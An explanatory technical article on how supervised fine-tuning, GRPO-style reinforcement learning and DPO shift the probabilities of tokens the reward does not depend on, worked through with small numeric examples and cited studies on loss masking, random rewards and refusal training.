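# How Training Objectives Affect Unrewarded Tokens in Language Models

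## What is an unrewarded token, and what counts as a side effect?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it can, for instance, follow instructions or solve mathematical problems. Fine-tuning rarely changes only the behaviour the developers intended to change. A model that has learned to answer arithmetic questions may also begin its answers differently, write longer reasoning, or do worse at a task that isn't in the new data.

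At each position the network takes the text so far and computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π(v | s) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here s is the text so far, z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Researchers call the distribution π the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Since the probabilities add up to one, a token can gain probability only if others lose it. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it, so its log probability is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities.

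Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that falls as the model's predictions get closer to what the trainer wants. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest. A gradient step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction, and the learning rate η sets how far.

Most research on fine-tuning concerns three objectives. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of every token in a target response. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores the model's own responses with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct, and makes higher-scoring responses more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable. Preference optimisation, mainly direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on pairs of responses to favour the chosen one over the rejected one.

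### Tokens that the reward does not depend on

An unrewarded token is a token in a trained response whose choice does not affect the reward, the preference or the lesson the trainer intends. Suppose the prompt is "What is 7 × 8?" and the model writes "Sure! 7 × 8 is 56." An automatic checker that looks for the 56 awards a point. It would have awarded the same point to "The answer is 56," so the opener "Sure!" is an unrewarded token (or two).

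The term "unrewarded token" has no settled definition, though researchers often describe such tokens. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026), which studies models that call software tools in several languages, observes that only the values of a call's arguments determine whether the language is right, while reinforcement learning typically spreads the reward evenly over all tokens. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that rewarded responses also contain generic templates, formatting phrases and unsupported explanations. Spreading the reward evenly reinforces these as strongly as the answer.

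Standard GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement learning method, gives every token in a response the same advantage, which is how much better the response scored than the average of the other responses to the same prompt. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool call with every argument correct but a required tag missing. The penalty for the missing tag also falls on the correct arguments.

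Zhai and colleagues also come closest to an operational test of which tokens matter. They feed a finished response back through the model with and without the checker's information in the prompt (such as a reference answer or a database error message), and measure how much the two next-token distributions differ at each position. They treat a token as relevant to the reward if the information changes the model's prediction at that position. In one example, the model's database query reads from a table that does not exist, and the error message shifts the prediction mostly at the table's name.

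This test can give a different result from the definition above, because the definition concerns a token's effect on the reward, while the test measures how the checker's information affects the token. If the reference answer began with "The answer is", those words would become more probable and count as relevant, although the check doesn't depend on them. A closing tag that the model would write anyway scores near zero, even if omitting it would lose the reward for correct format.

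Any definition of this kind is also complicated by early tokens, which can affect the reward by changing what comes after them. If "Sure!" tends to lead to a hasty answer and "Let me work it out" to a careful one, the opener affects the reward on average, even though swapping it in a finished response would not change the reward. It seems safest to treat "unrewarded" as a matter of degree and to judge it with the rest of the response held fixed.

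### Text that the loss leaves out

Three kinds of tokens are relevant to what fine-tuning does beyond what the trainer had in mind. The first kind, which includes openers, turns of phrase and much of the reasoning text, receives a training signal although nobody chose its content. The second kind appears in the training examples but receives no signal because the trainer excluded it from the loss. The third kind receives no signal because it follows prompts that never occur in the training data, and these tokens are far more numerous than the excluded ones.

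A loss mask is a rule that leaves chosen token positions out of the training loss. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of instruction tuning on open data, defines the mask as a multiplier on each token's loss term, equal to 1 for tokens in the target response and 0 for tokens in the user's prompt. The mask removes the penalty for predicting the prompt badly, but, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka stresses, the prompt stays in the input and the model can still use it when predicting the response.

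The mask is easy to leave out. In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, a series of notes on LessWrong, Marks calls this by far the most common mistake he sees in empirical alignment research. If a user asks for a joke and the target reply is a refusal to joke, the loss should cover only the refusal; otherwise the model also learns to write users' requests. The same thread contains a second-hand story about a customer-service model from 2021 that was trained without the mask and made a sexual remark while its developer was demonstrating it to a potential customer. The developer eventually worked out that a user had once typed the remark to the model. The story is an anecdote, but one would expect a model trained on users' messages to reproduce them.

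Masks serve a similar purpose when the model acts as an agent, calling tools and reading the results. The training text then alternates between the model's own tokens and database rows, web pages or terminal output. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, gives the usual rule that the loss should cover only tokens the policy produced. According to *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, training without the mask would reward the model for memorising a particular database's contents. Omitting the mask can also make training unstable. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports large spikes in gradient size when no mask was used and the environment emitted unexpected text.

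Some researchers doubt that prompts should be excluded from the loss. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes computing the loss on instructions as well as responses, leaving out only the fixed template tokens. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) gives prompts and responses separate adjustable weights, and treats the usual mask as the setting with 0 for prompts and 1 for responses. It suggests that a model may struggle with novel prompts if it gets no signal from prompts in training, and that full weight on responses may lead it to overfit their common patterns.

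### How a token changes without a gradient of its own

Masked positions and prompts outside the training data add nothing to the gradient. Training still changes the model's predictions for both, because the model uses the same weights for every prediction.

Let A be a response in the training data and B any other response, to the same prompt or a different one. One step of SFT on A moves the weights by η times the gradient of log π(A). To first order, the log-probability of B then changes by

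Δ log π(B) ≈ η · ⟨∇ log π(A), ∇ log π(B)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is the sum of the two gradients multiplied weight by weight. B becomes more probable to the extent that the weight changes that make A more probable also do so for B. If the inner product is zero, B's probability doesn't change to first order, and if it is negative, B becomes less probable even though training didn't penalize it.

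For example, suppose a network has two weights, and the gradient is (2, 1) for A and (1, 1) for B. The inner product is 2 + 1 = 3, so with η = 0.01 the log-probability of B rises by 0.03, which makes B about 3% more probable than it was. If the gradient for B were (1, −3) instead, the inner product would be 2 − 3 = −1, and B would become about 1% less probable.

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derive the relation in matrix form for the whole vocabulary; the line above is the case of a single response. Their version has three factors. The first depends only on the model's current probabilities for B. The second, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly a change made for one input affects the other. The third is the direction in which the loss pushes the logits on A, and it is the only factor whose form depends on the objective. In reinforcement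 learning, for instance, it includes the response's reward or advantage as a multiplier.

A small network that classifies handwritten digits illustrates the effect. A training step that teaches the network to label one image "4" also raises the probability of "4" for similar-looking images, whatever their true label. Over many steps, this influence builds up between similar-looking digits, and the network ends up giving extra probability to "9" when the image shows a 4.

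In a language model, the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the inner product is a sum with one term for each pairing of a token from A with a token from B. "Sure!" therefore contributes to the change in every token of B, as does "56". The size of these contributions has to be measured, and *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) reports a relevant measurement of the model's features, the list of numbers that represents the text so far just before the last layer. The average cosine similarity between the features of distinct samples was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

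Tomihari splits the kernel into two parts, one of which depends only on these features. If the features never point in opposing directions, then when a response is rewarded, that part of the update boosts the sampled token more than any other token in every other context. For example, rewarding "Sure!" after an arithmetic prompt would also boost it after prompts unrelated to arithmetic. The other part of the kernel is sensitive to context and can offset this boost, so the effect is only a tendency.

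The formula holds for one small step. Over thousands of steps, the gradients change as the weights change, sometimes very fast. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on 50,000 recorded sessions in which an agent types commands into a terminal. Terminal output made up about 45% of the tokens. One version of the training masked this output, as is usual, and the other trained on it. At the start, the gradient for the agent's reasoning and commands had a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the gradient for the terminal output, so a step on either would have improved both. The similarity fell to noise level within 10 to 20 of the 781 steps. By the end, the model trained with masking predicted terminal output worse than the original model did across most of the sequence.

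The first-order formula alone does not explain this decline. With the two gradients at right angles, a step on the agent's tokens should barely change the prediction of terminal output. Presumably the decline comes from the higher-order terms that the formula drops, or from correlations that are too small to measure at any one step but add up over hundreds of steps. Either way, a near-zero inner product at one step is weak evidence that a prediction will stay accurate throughout training.

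### Side effects and how to measure them

A side effect is a change in the model's behaviour that the trainer neither asked for nor measured during training. Because this depends on what the trainer wanted and measured, the same change can be a side effect in one project and the goal of another. Side effects are not necessarily harmful.

The terminal experiment shows how such a change can go unnoticed if one looks only at the scores right after SFT. At that point, the two versions of the smaller model scored about the same on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks. They solved 4.5% (output masked) and 4.4% (output included) in a single attempt. Zhang and colleagues then gave both the same GRPO training, and the scores separated to 5.6% and 7.2%. With the larger model, the masked version stayed ahead in single attempts (12.3% against 11.0%) but fell behind on success in at least one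 of 16 attempts (23.6% against 27.0%). The reported error margins cover repeated attempts at the tasks but not repeated training runs, so gaps of this size are only suggestive.

Benchmarks, then, are a coarse instrument. A finer one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, zero when they are equal. For a starting distribution p and a trained distribution q over the next token,

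KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

*LoGRA* (2026) uses this form, with natural logarithms and both models scored on the same text. Suppose the starting model opens with "Sure" or "The" with probability 0.5 each, and training changes these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. With the trained model first, it is about 0.37. The measure is not symmetric, and a reported value means little unless the reader knows the direction and the text.

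KL divergence also grows slowly at first. *LoGRA* includes a short proof that its slope is zero at the starting point, although individual token probabilities are already changing there. In the example, a shift from 0.50 to 0.51 gives a divergence of about 0.0002, and doubling the shift quadruples the divergence to about 0.0008. A small average can therefore hide many small shifts in wording. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* explains that reinforcement learning often includes a KL penalty for drifting from a reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model.

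### Who wrote the text

On-policy data is text sampled from the current model. Off-policy data comes from a person, another model or an earlier version of the same model. The difference matters because a model assigns fairly high probability to text it samples, whereas off-policy text often contains tokens to which it assigns low probability.

Reinforcement learning typically uses the model's own text, and SFT typically uses demonstrations. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (Lv, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) notes this difference, then expresses both methods as a single gradient with different weights. The mathematics doesn't require either pairing, because who wrote the training tokens is separate from whether the training signal depends on them. For example, SFT can use the model's own answers, which makes the text on-policy, but every token still gets the same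 upward push, right or wrong. DPO can use either pairs sampled from the model or pairs from a fixed collection.

Comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning tend not to separate the source of the text from the way it is scored, since switching methods usually changes both. *RL's Razor* reports that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT even when both reach the same accuracy on the new task. It attributes the forgetting to the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, rather than to the algorithm itself. If that is right, knowing which method was used explains little by itself, and we still have to ask whether the objective, the source of the text or the content of the signal determines what else changes.

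## Which tokens do supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning push on?

The gradients of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning partly answer this question, and a two-token response is enough to show how they differ. Suppose the prompt is "What is 5 + 7?" and the model replies with an opener and then an answer. The opener is "Sure" with probability 0.7 or "Well" with probability 0.3. After either opener, the answer is "12" with probability 0.6 or "13" with probability 0.4. An automatic checker gives a reward of 1 for "12" and 0 for "13", so the opener is an unrewarded token.

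### The gradient of supervised fine-tuning

At each position SFT minimises −log π(y | s), where y is the target token and s is the text before it. By the softmax formula, log π(y | s) equals z(y) − log Σ exp(z(u)). Its derivative with respect to the logit of any token v is

∂ log π(y | s) / ∂z(v) = 1[v = y] − π(v | s)

The bracket equals 1 if v is the target and 0 otherwise. A gradient step therefore moves the logits in the direction of the one-hot target (1 for the target token and 0 for every other token) minus the predicted probabilities. Below, a "push" means this movement before multiplication by the learning rate. It is only one position's contribution, since pushes at other positions also affect the token through the shared weights.

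If the target response is "Well 12", SFT pushes the logit of "Well" up by 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the logit of "Sure" down by 0.7. It pushes "12" up by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and "13" down by 0.4. The opener gets nearly twice the push of the answer, even though the trainer doesn't care about the opener. Every target token has weight one in the loss, so the size of its push depends only on the probability the model gave it. A target token with probability 0.99, for example, gets a push of 0.01.

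Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that this is a problem because a demonstration usually mixes essential reasoning with interchangeable word choices, formatting conventions and occasional errors. An improbable target token may contain something the model has yet to learn, or it may be one of several good wordings, another of which the model finds more probable. SFT pushes up the token's probability equally hard in both cases. They also prove that reweighting tokens cannot reverse this push unless some weights are negative. A smaller weight on "Well" would make its probability rise more slowly, but would not make it fall.

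With many demonstrations, the average push on a token v is q(v) − π(v), where q(v) is how often the demonstrators use v at that point and π(v) is the probability the model gives it. The push shrinks only as π(v) approaches q(v), so SFT trains the model to copy the demonstrators' wording habits along with their answers.

### The policy gradient and GRPO

Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward, J = Σ π(y) R(y), where the sum runs over all possible responses y and R(y) is the reward. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇ log π(y), the gradient is

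∇J = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇ log π(y) = E[ R(y) · Σ ∇ log π(y_t | s_t) ]

The expectation E is over responses y sampled from the model, and the inner sum is over the tokens y_t of each response, where s_t is the text before y_t. SFT would compute the same sum if y were the target response. Reinforcement learning multiplies this sum by the reward, which is the same for every token in the response.

In practice, trainers subtract a baseline b from the reward to reduce noise and use the resulting advantage, A = R − b. Han and Hu (2026) give the standard proof in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged, provided b does not depend on the response it is applied to. In the example, the baseline is the average reward of 0.6, so the advantage is 0.4 for a correct response and −0.6 for a wrong one.

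A single sampled "Well 12" pushes "Well" by 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and "12" by 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. These are the SFT pushes scaled down by the same factor, and the opener still gets the larger one. The two methods come apart only when we average over all the responses the model might have sampled:

| Response | Probability | Advantage | Push on "Well" | Push on "12" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well 12 | 0.18 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
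| Well 13 | 0.12 | −0.6 | −0.42 | 0.36 |
| Sure 12 | 0.42 | 0.4 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| Sure 13 | 0.28 | −0.6 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Average | | | 0 | 0.24 |

A wrong answer pushes "12" up as well, because lowering the logit of "13" goes together with raising its rival.

GRPO takes its baseline from the group. With G responses to a prompt, response i gets the advantage

A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G)

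where std is the standard deviation. It then maximises

(1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t min( r_it · A_i, clip(r_it, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here |y_i| is the number of tokens in response i, and r_it is the probability of its token t under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. The clip function limits this ratio to a band around 1, and the last term, the KL term, penalises distance from a reference model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) uses this form. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) omits the length factor and the KL term, so results reported for "GRPO" do not always come from the same formula.

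If three of five responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 0.82 for the correct responses and −1.22 for the incorrect ones, which roughly doubles every push without changing the relative sizes. If only one of 16 responses is correct, its advantage is about 3.9, and whatever opener it happened to have gets a similarly large push. If all the responses in a group fail, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model. *S-GRPO* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by adding a reference answer to such groups.

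### Why the average push on an unrewarded token is zero

The zero in the table follows from a general result. Fix the text s before some position, and let Q(v) be the average advantage of the responses that continue with token v. The expected contribution of this position to the gradient is

Σ π(v | s) Q(v) ∇ log π(v | s) = Σ Q(v) ∇π(v | s)

where both sums run over the vocabulary. If the choice of token has no bearing on the reward, Q(v) has the same value c for every v. The expression then becomes c · ∇ Σ π(v | s), and because probabilities always sum to 1, this is c · ∇1 = 0.

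The constant c need not be zero. Suppose the model adds either "Done" or "Easy" after its answer. After the answer "12", the advantage is 0.4 whichever remark follows, so each update raises the probability of the remark that was sampled. This lowers the probability of the other remark, and the model samples the two in proportions that make these changes cancel on average. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia et al., 2025) states this as a lemma: adding a constant that depends only on the preceding text does not change the expected policy gradient.

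He and colleagues also prove that a single reward for the whole response can give, on average, the same gradient as separate rewards for each token would, if those were known. The earlier complaint that a uniform reward reinforces templates and stock phrases as strongly as the answer therefore does not hold on average. Within any one response, the complaint is justified and the problem is even worse, since "Well" got 0.28 and "12" only 0.16.

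The proof shows only that the opener's own position contributes nothing to the expected gradient. Gradient updates from the answer tokens can still change the opener through the shared weights.

### Why it matters who wrote the text

SFT has no zero of this kind, and Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, make the comparison exact. They rewrite the SFT gradient for a demonstration y* as an average over responses y sampled from the model:

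∇ log π(y*) = E[ (1 / π(y)) · 1[y = y*] · ∇ log π(y) ]

This is a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration word for word and 0 for anything else, weighted by one over the response's probability. "Well 12" has probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so its weight is about 5.6. With the exact-match reward alone, the average push on "Well" would be 0.18 × 0.7 = 0.126, and multiplying by the weight brings it back to 0.7. "Sure 12" and "Well 13" both get a reward of 0 because neither matches the demonstration exactly. The loss therefore rewards the opener, even though the trainer didn't intend it to.

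Wu and colleagues blame unstable training on the inverse-probability weight, which grows without limit as the probability falls, and they propose reweighting the loss to cancel it. However, the model would rarely sample an improbable response, and this low probability cancels the large weight, so SFT's push on a target logit never exceeds 1. SFT still pushes rare tokens much harder than reinforcement learning does. If a token with probability 0.01 is the only one that earns a reward of 1, the policy gradient pushes it by 0.0099 on average, and SFT pushes it by 0.99.

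The two methods are much more alike for a response already in the batch. Lv and colleagues write the gradient of each as a product of four factors: a mask that switches off risky updates, an inverse probability, an advantage, and the gradient of the response's probability. SFT and the plain policy gradient use the same inverse probability, so both push hardest on the least likely tokens of a response. They differ in which responses enter the batch and in the advantage, which is always 1 for SFT.

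We can combine these two differences in a short formula. Suppose the author of the training text uses an unrewarded token v with frequency q(v), and the average advantage over that text is Ā. Then the average push on v is

Ā · (q(v) − π(v))

The average push on an unrewarded token is zero if the advantages average to zero or if the text's author uses the token exactly as often as the model would. Neither condition usually holds for SFT on outside demonstrations, but both hold for the policy gradient with an accurate baseline.

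SFT on the model's own correct answers meets only the second condition. The trainer samples responses, discards the wrong ones and fine-tunes on the rest with an advantage of 1. The opener doesn't affect correctness, so 30% of the remaining responses still begin with "Well", and the average push on that token is 1 × (0.3 − 0.3) = 0. The push on the answer is 0.4 per kept response, or 0.24 per sampled response, the same as with the policy gradient. Keeping only the correct responses amounts to using the raw reward without a baseline.

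However, using a reward does not by itself keep the average push on the opener at zero when someone else wrote the text. Suppose another author always opens with "Well" and answers correctly 90% of the time, and the trainer keeps the baseline of 0.6. The average advantage is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so "Well" gets an average push of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The average push would be zero if the trainer used this author's own average, 0.9, as the baseline.

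| Training text | Multiplier on each token | Average push on "Well" | Average push on "12" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration "Well 12" | 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Model's own responses, all kept | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model's own responses, correct ones only | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Model's own responses | reward − 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Another author's responses | reward − 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The zeros for the model's own text hold only when the text is sampled from the current model's own probabilities. If a trainer stores 16 correct responses, seven of which begin with "Well", and trains on them repeatedly, SFT will pull the probability of "Well" towards 7/16, or 44%. If the trainer instead always takes the most likely token when collecting responses, they all begin with "Sure", and SFT pushes "Sure" up by 0.3 even though the model wrote all the text. A later section covers experiments on whether the source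 of the text also explains how much a model forgets.

### When the push is not zero

The most direct exception is a token that affects success. Suppose "Well" leads to "12" with probability 0.8 and "Sure" with probability 0.6. The overall success rate is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.66. The average push on a token is its probability times the difference between its own success rate and the overall rate. For "Well", this is 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.66) = 0.042, about a fifth of the average push on the answer. Because the model picks the opener at random given the prompt, the comparison resembles a randomised trial, and on average the push reflects a real effect of the opener on the answer. This push may still count as a side effect if the trainer did not want every reply to start with "Well".

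Chance associations produce the noise in the gradient. For one sampled response in the original example, the push on "Well" averages zero with a standard deviation of √(0.24 × 0.21), or about 0.22. Averaging over 16 responses reduces this to about 0.06, compared with an average push of 0.24 on the answer. Without the baseline, the standard deviation for one response would be about 0.35. Han and Hu note that the mean reward is not the baseline that minimises noise, because longer responses have larger gradients and length tends to correlate with reward.

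Under reinforcement learning, random changes in the opener's probability persist. If one step happens to raise "Well" from 0.30 to 0.32, then 32% of the next responses begin with it and the average push is still zero, so the probability follows a random walk. After 100 steps, the typical drift in the logit is about ten times that of one step, provided that rewards still vary within each group. SFT, by contrast, always pushes the probability towards the demonstrators' frequency. In GRPO, the KL term can pull the opener's probability back towards the reference model's, if the trainer includes that term.

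Clipping introduces an error that averaging does not remove, because some of the pushes that would have cancelled are missing. GRPO often takes several gradient steps on the same batch of responses, so the current model moves away from the model that sampled them. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push from the clipped term once its probability has risen by more than 20%. "Well" reaches that limit at a probability of 0.36 and "Sure" at 0.84. Chen and colleagues point out that the limit allows larger absolute increases for tokens that were already likely.

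A simpler rule, which weights each token by the probability ratio but caps the ratio, shows how large the error can be. If the sampling model gave "Well" a probability of 0.2 and the current model gives it 0.3, the ratios are 1.5 for "Well" and 0.875 for "Sure". With a constant advantage of 1, the average push on "Well" is 0.2 × 1.5 × 0.7 − 0.8 × 0.875 × 0.3 = 0, as it should be. With the ratio capped at 1.25, it is −0.035. The two models' probabilities can differ slightly even before the first update, because training systems usually generate text with one program and compute gradients with another.

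Subtracting the group's mean reward fixes this for the opener, because the advantages then average to zero at the start of the response. The leftover push on the closing remark doesn't cancel, because the advantage after "12" is always positive. Han and Hu prove that when the trainer caps or clips ratios token by token, the group-mean baseline generally leaves a bias, and that also subtracting the average weighted gradient at each position can remove it.

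GRPO's length factor can also push on an opener that doesn't affect correctness. It divides each token's push by the length of the response, which does no harm if length is unrelated to correctness. But suppose that after "Well" correct responses have 10 tokens and wrong ones 20, perhaps because the model rambles when it makes a mistake, while after "Sure" every response has 10. Both openers still lead to "12" 60% of the time. The average advantage divided by length is 0.6 × 0.4/10 − 0.4 × 0.6/20 = 0.012 after "Well" and zero after "Sure", because the negative advantages of the wrong responses after "Well" are divided by a larger number. "Well" therefore gets an average push of 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.012, or about 0.0025, a little over a tenth of the push on the answer. The variant Dr. GRPO, as Han and Hu present it, omits both the length factor and the division by the standard deviation.

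### Training on random rewards

Random rewards can improve a model's accuracy, even though all tokens are unrewarded when a coin toss decides every reward. The advantage then has mean zero and is independent of the text, so without clipping the average push is zero at every position, and one would expect the model to drift without getting better. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable reward checks, reports that random rewards improved the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

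According to Chen and colleagues, the researchers who first reported these gains attributed them to clipping. On this explanation, clipping leaves more room for already likely tokens, so training would amplify whatever the model tended to do before, which for Qwen included reasoning in the style of computer code. Chen and colleagues derive an upper bound on the total effect of upper clipping and conclude that the effect is too weak to act as a learning signal. They also find that clipping lowers the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over its options, which makes its responses more predictable. However, lower entropy alone did not guarantee better accuracy.

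For unrewarded tokens, though, a fall in entropy is already a side effect. Li and colleagues show that minimising entropy directly pushes each logit by π(v) · (log π(v) + H), where H is the entropy. In the example, H is 0.61 for the opener, and this pushes the logit for "Sure" up by about 0.18, even though neither opener is better. Clipping doesn't follow this formula exactly, but if it also lowers entropy, common phrases would probably become more common.

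A second explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's original training data. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also argues for this explanation, and tests random rewards, inverted rewards, and rewards for a common wrong answer. Contamination explains the MATH-500 result well, but probably not every case, because Chen and colleagues report gains in Llama and QwQ models too.

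*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the contamination problem by generating new arithmetic problems. The study used two checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main training on web text and one from slightly later, after some training on more selective data. Both learned from the same stored responses with the same random rewards, in 16 pairs of 500-update runs. When the earlier checkpoint wrote the responses, its accuracy rose by an average of 0.6 points from 2.5%, while the later checkpoint's rose by 4.5 points from 13.5%. When the later checkpoint wrote them, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points, respectively. Since the responses and rewards were identical for both checkpoints, they cannot explain why the later one gained more.

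Individual runs varied widely. On the earlier checkpoint's responses, the later checkpoint gained only 4.5 points on average, but its best run reached 80% accuracy. A random walk would produce roughly this pattern, and could also account for part of the average gain. Suppose a model has a 2.5% chance of answering correctly, and the gap between the correct answer's logit and its rival's moves by 2, up or down with equal probability. The chance of a correct answer becomes 15.9% or 0.3%, which averages 8.1%. Starting from 13.5%, the same movement gives an average of 27.8%. Because a weak model has more accuracy to gain than to lose, logit changes that average zero can still raise its average accuracy.

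This arithmetic cannot fully explain the gains. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens and trained a checkpoint that started at 20.5% accuracy. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs ended at 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The prompt evidently influences which of the model's behaviors the random updates can strengthen. Mao and colleagues conclude that the gains depend on abilities the model already has but does not yet use reliably. *Checking the Checkers* describes the dispute as open because the experiments differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

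### Why refusal training acts mostly on the first few tokens

The zero-push result also helps explain why the gradient in safety training, in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests, concentrates on the opening words of a response. Those words often settle whether the response is harmful. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves that the gradient at each position is a covariance between the expected harm of the response and that position's ∇ log π. Once the text so far has settled whether the response is harmful, later tokens cannot change the expected harm, so the covariance is zero and they get no push, like the closing remark after "12".

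That argument concerns training on a measure of harm, which SFT on written refusals doesn't use. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for SFT and DPO with a different argument. After "I can't help with", a model with no safety training already predicts the rest of the refusal fairly well. The SFT push on a target token is 1 minus its probability, so it is large for the tokens that begin the refusal and small for those that continue it. The paper's proof assumes that, from some position onward, the model gives each correct next token a probability close to 1.

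Lyu and colleagues checked this assumption on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful instructions. The probability of the next refusal token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off, but they treat values of around 0.5 as high for ordinary language. At a probability of 0.5, the SFT push on the target token is still 0.5. The measurements therefore support the claim that the gradient weakens late in the refusal, but not that it disappears. A refusal with an unusual ending would still receive strong pushes there.

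## What does preference optimisation do to tokens the preference is not about?

SFT and reinforcement learning both compute their gradients one response at a time, whereas preference optimisation compares a chosen response with a rejected one. Much of the text in a pair may have nothing to do with the choice. For example, both responses might open politely, follow the same format and differ only in the answer. DPO leaves the shared text before the first difference alone, but it usually affects the shared text after it.

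### The gradient of DPO

DPO comes from the same aim as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which is to earn a high reward r while staying close to a reference model. The policy that best achieves this aim satisfies

r(y) = β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + constant

where β is the strength of the penalty and the constant depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, gives the probability that someone prefers response y⁺ to response y⁻ as σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). Substituting the first formula into the second eliminates the reward and leaves a loss that involves only the two models:

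L = −log σ(m), with m = β · [ log( π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺) ) − log( π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻) ) ]

The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)), and the reference model never changes. A gradient step therefore moves the weights in the direction

β · (1 − σ(m)) · [ ∇ log π(y⁺) − ∇ log π(y⁻) ]

The bracket is the SFT gradient for the chosen response minus the SFT gradient for the rejected one. The factor in front, called the weight below, is the same for every token of both responses. At the start of training the model equals its reference, so m = 0 and σ(m) = 0.5. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the weight is 0.05. It shrinks slowly as the model learns to separate the pair. It reaches 0.01 when m reaches 2.2, and by then the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's has grown by a factor of more than three billion.

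Where the two responses have the same text so far, the model's predicted probabilities are the same for both and cancel in the subtraction. If the next token is also the same, everything cancels, so training does not push on a shared prefix. If the next token differs, training raises the chosen token's logit and lowers the rejected token's logit, both by the full weight, however probable either token was. After that, the contexts differ and the probabilities no longer cancel, so training pushes up every later token of the chosen response and pushes down every later token of the rejected one, including words that appear in both.

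In the two-token example, the model opens with "Sure" (0.7) or "Well" (0.3) and answers "12" (0.6) or "13" (0.4). If the trainer prefers correct answers and ignores openers, four kinds of pair can occur. The last three columns give the pushes at the start of training. The frequencies hold if the model wrote both responses.

| Chosen | Rejected | Frequency | "Well" | "12" after "Well" | "12" after "Sure" |
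|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 12 | Sure 13 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Well 12 | Well 13 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Well 12 | Sure 13 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Sure 12 | Well 13 | 0.21 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Average | | | 0 | 0.015 | 0.035 |

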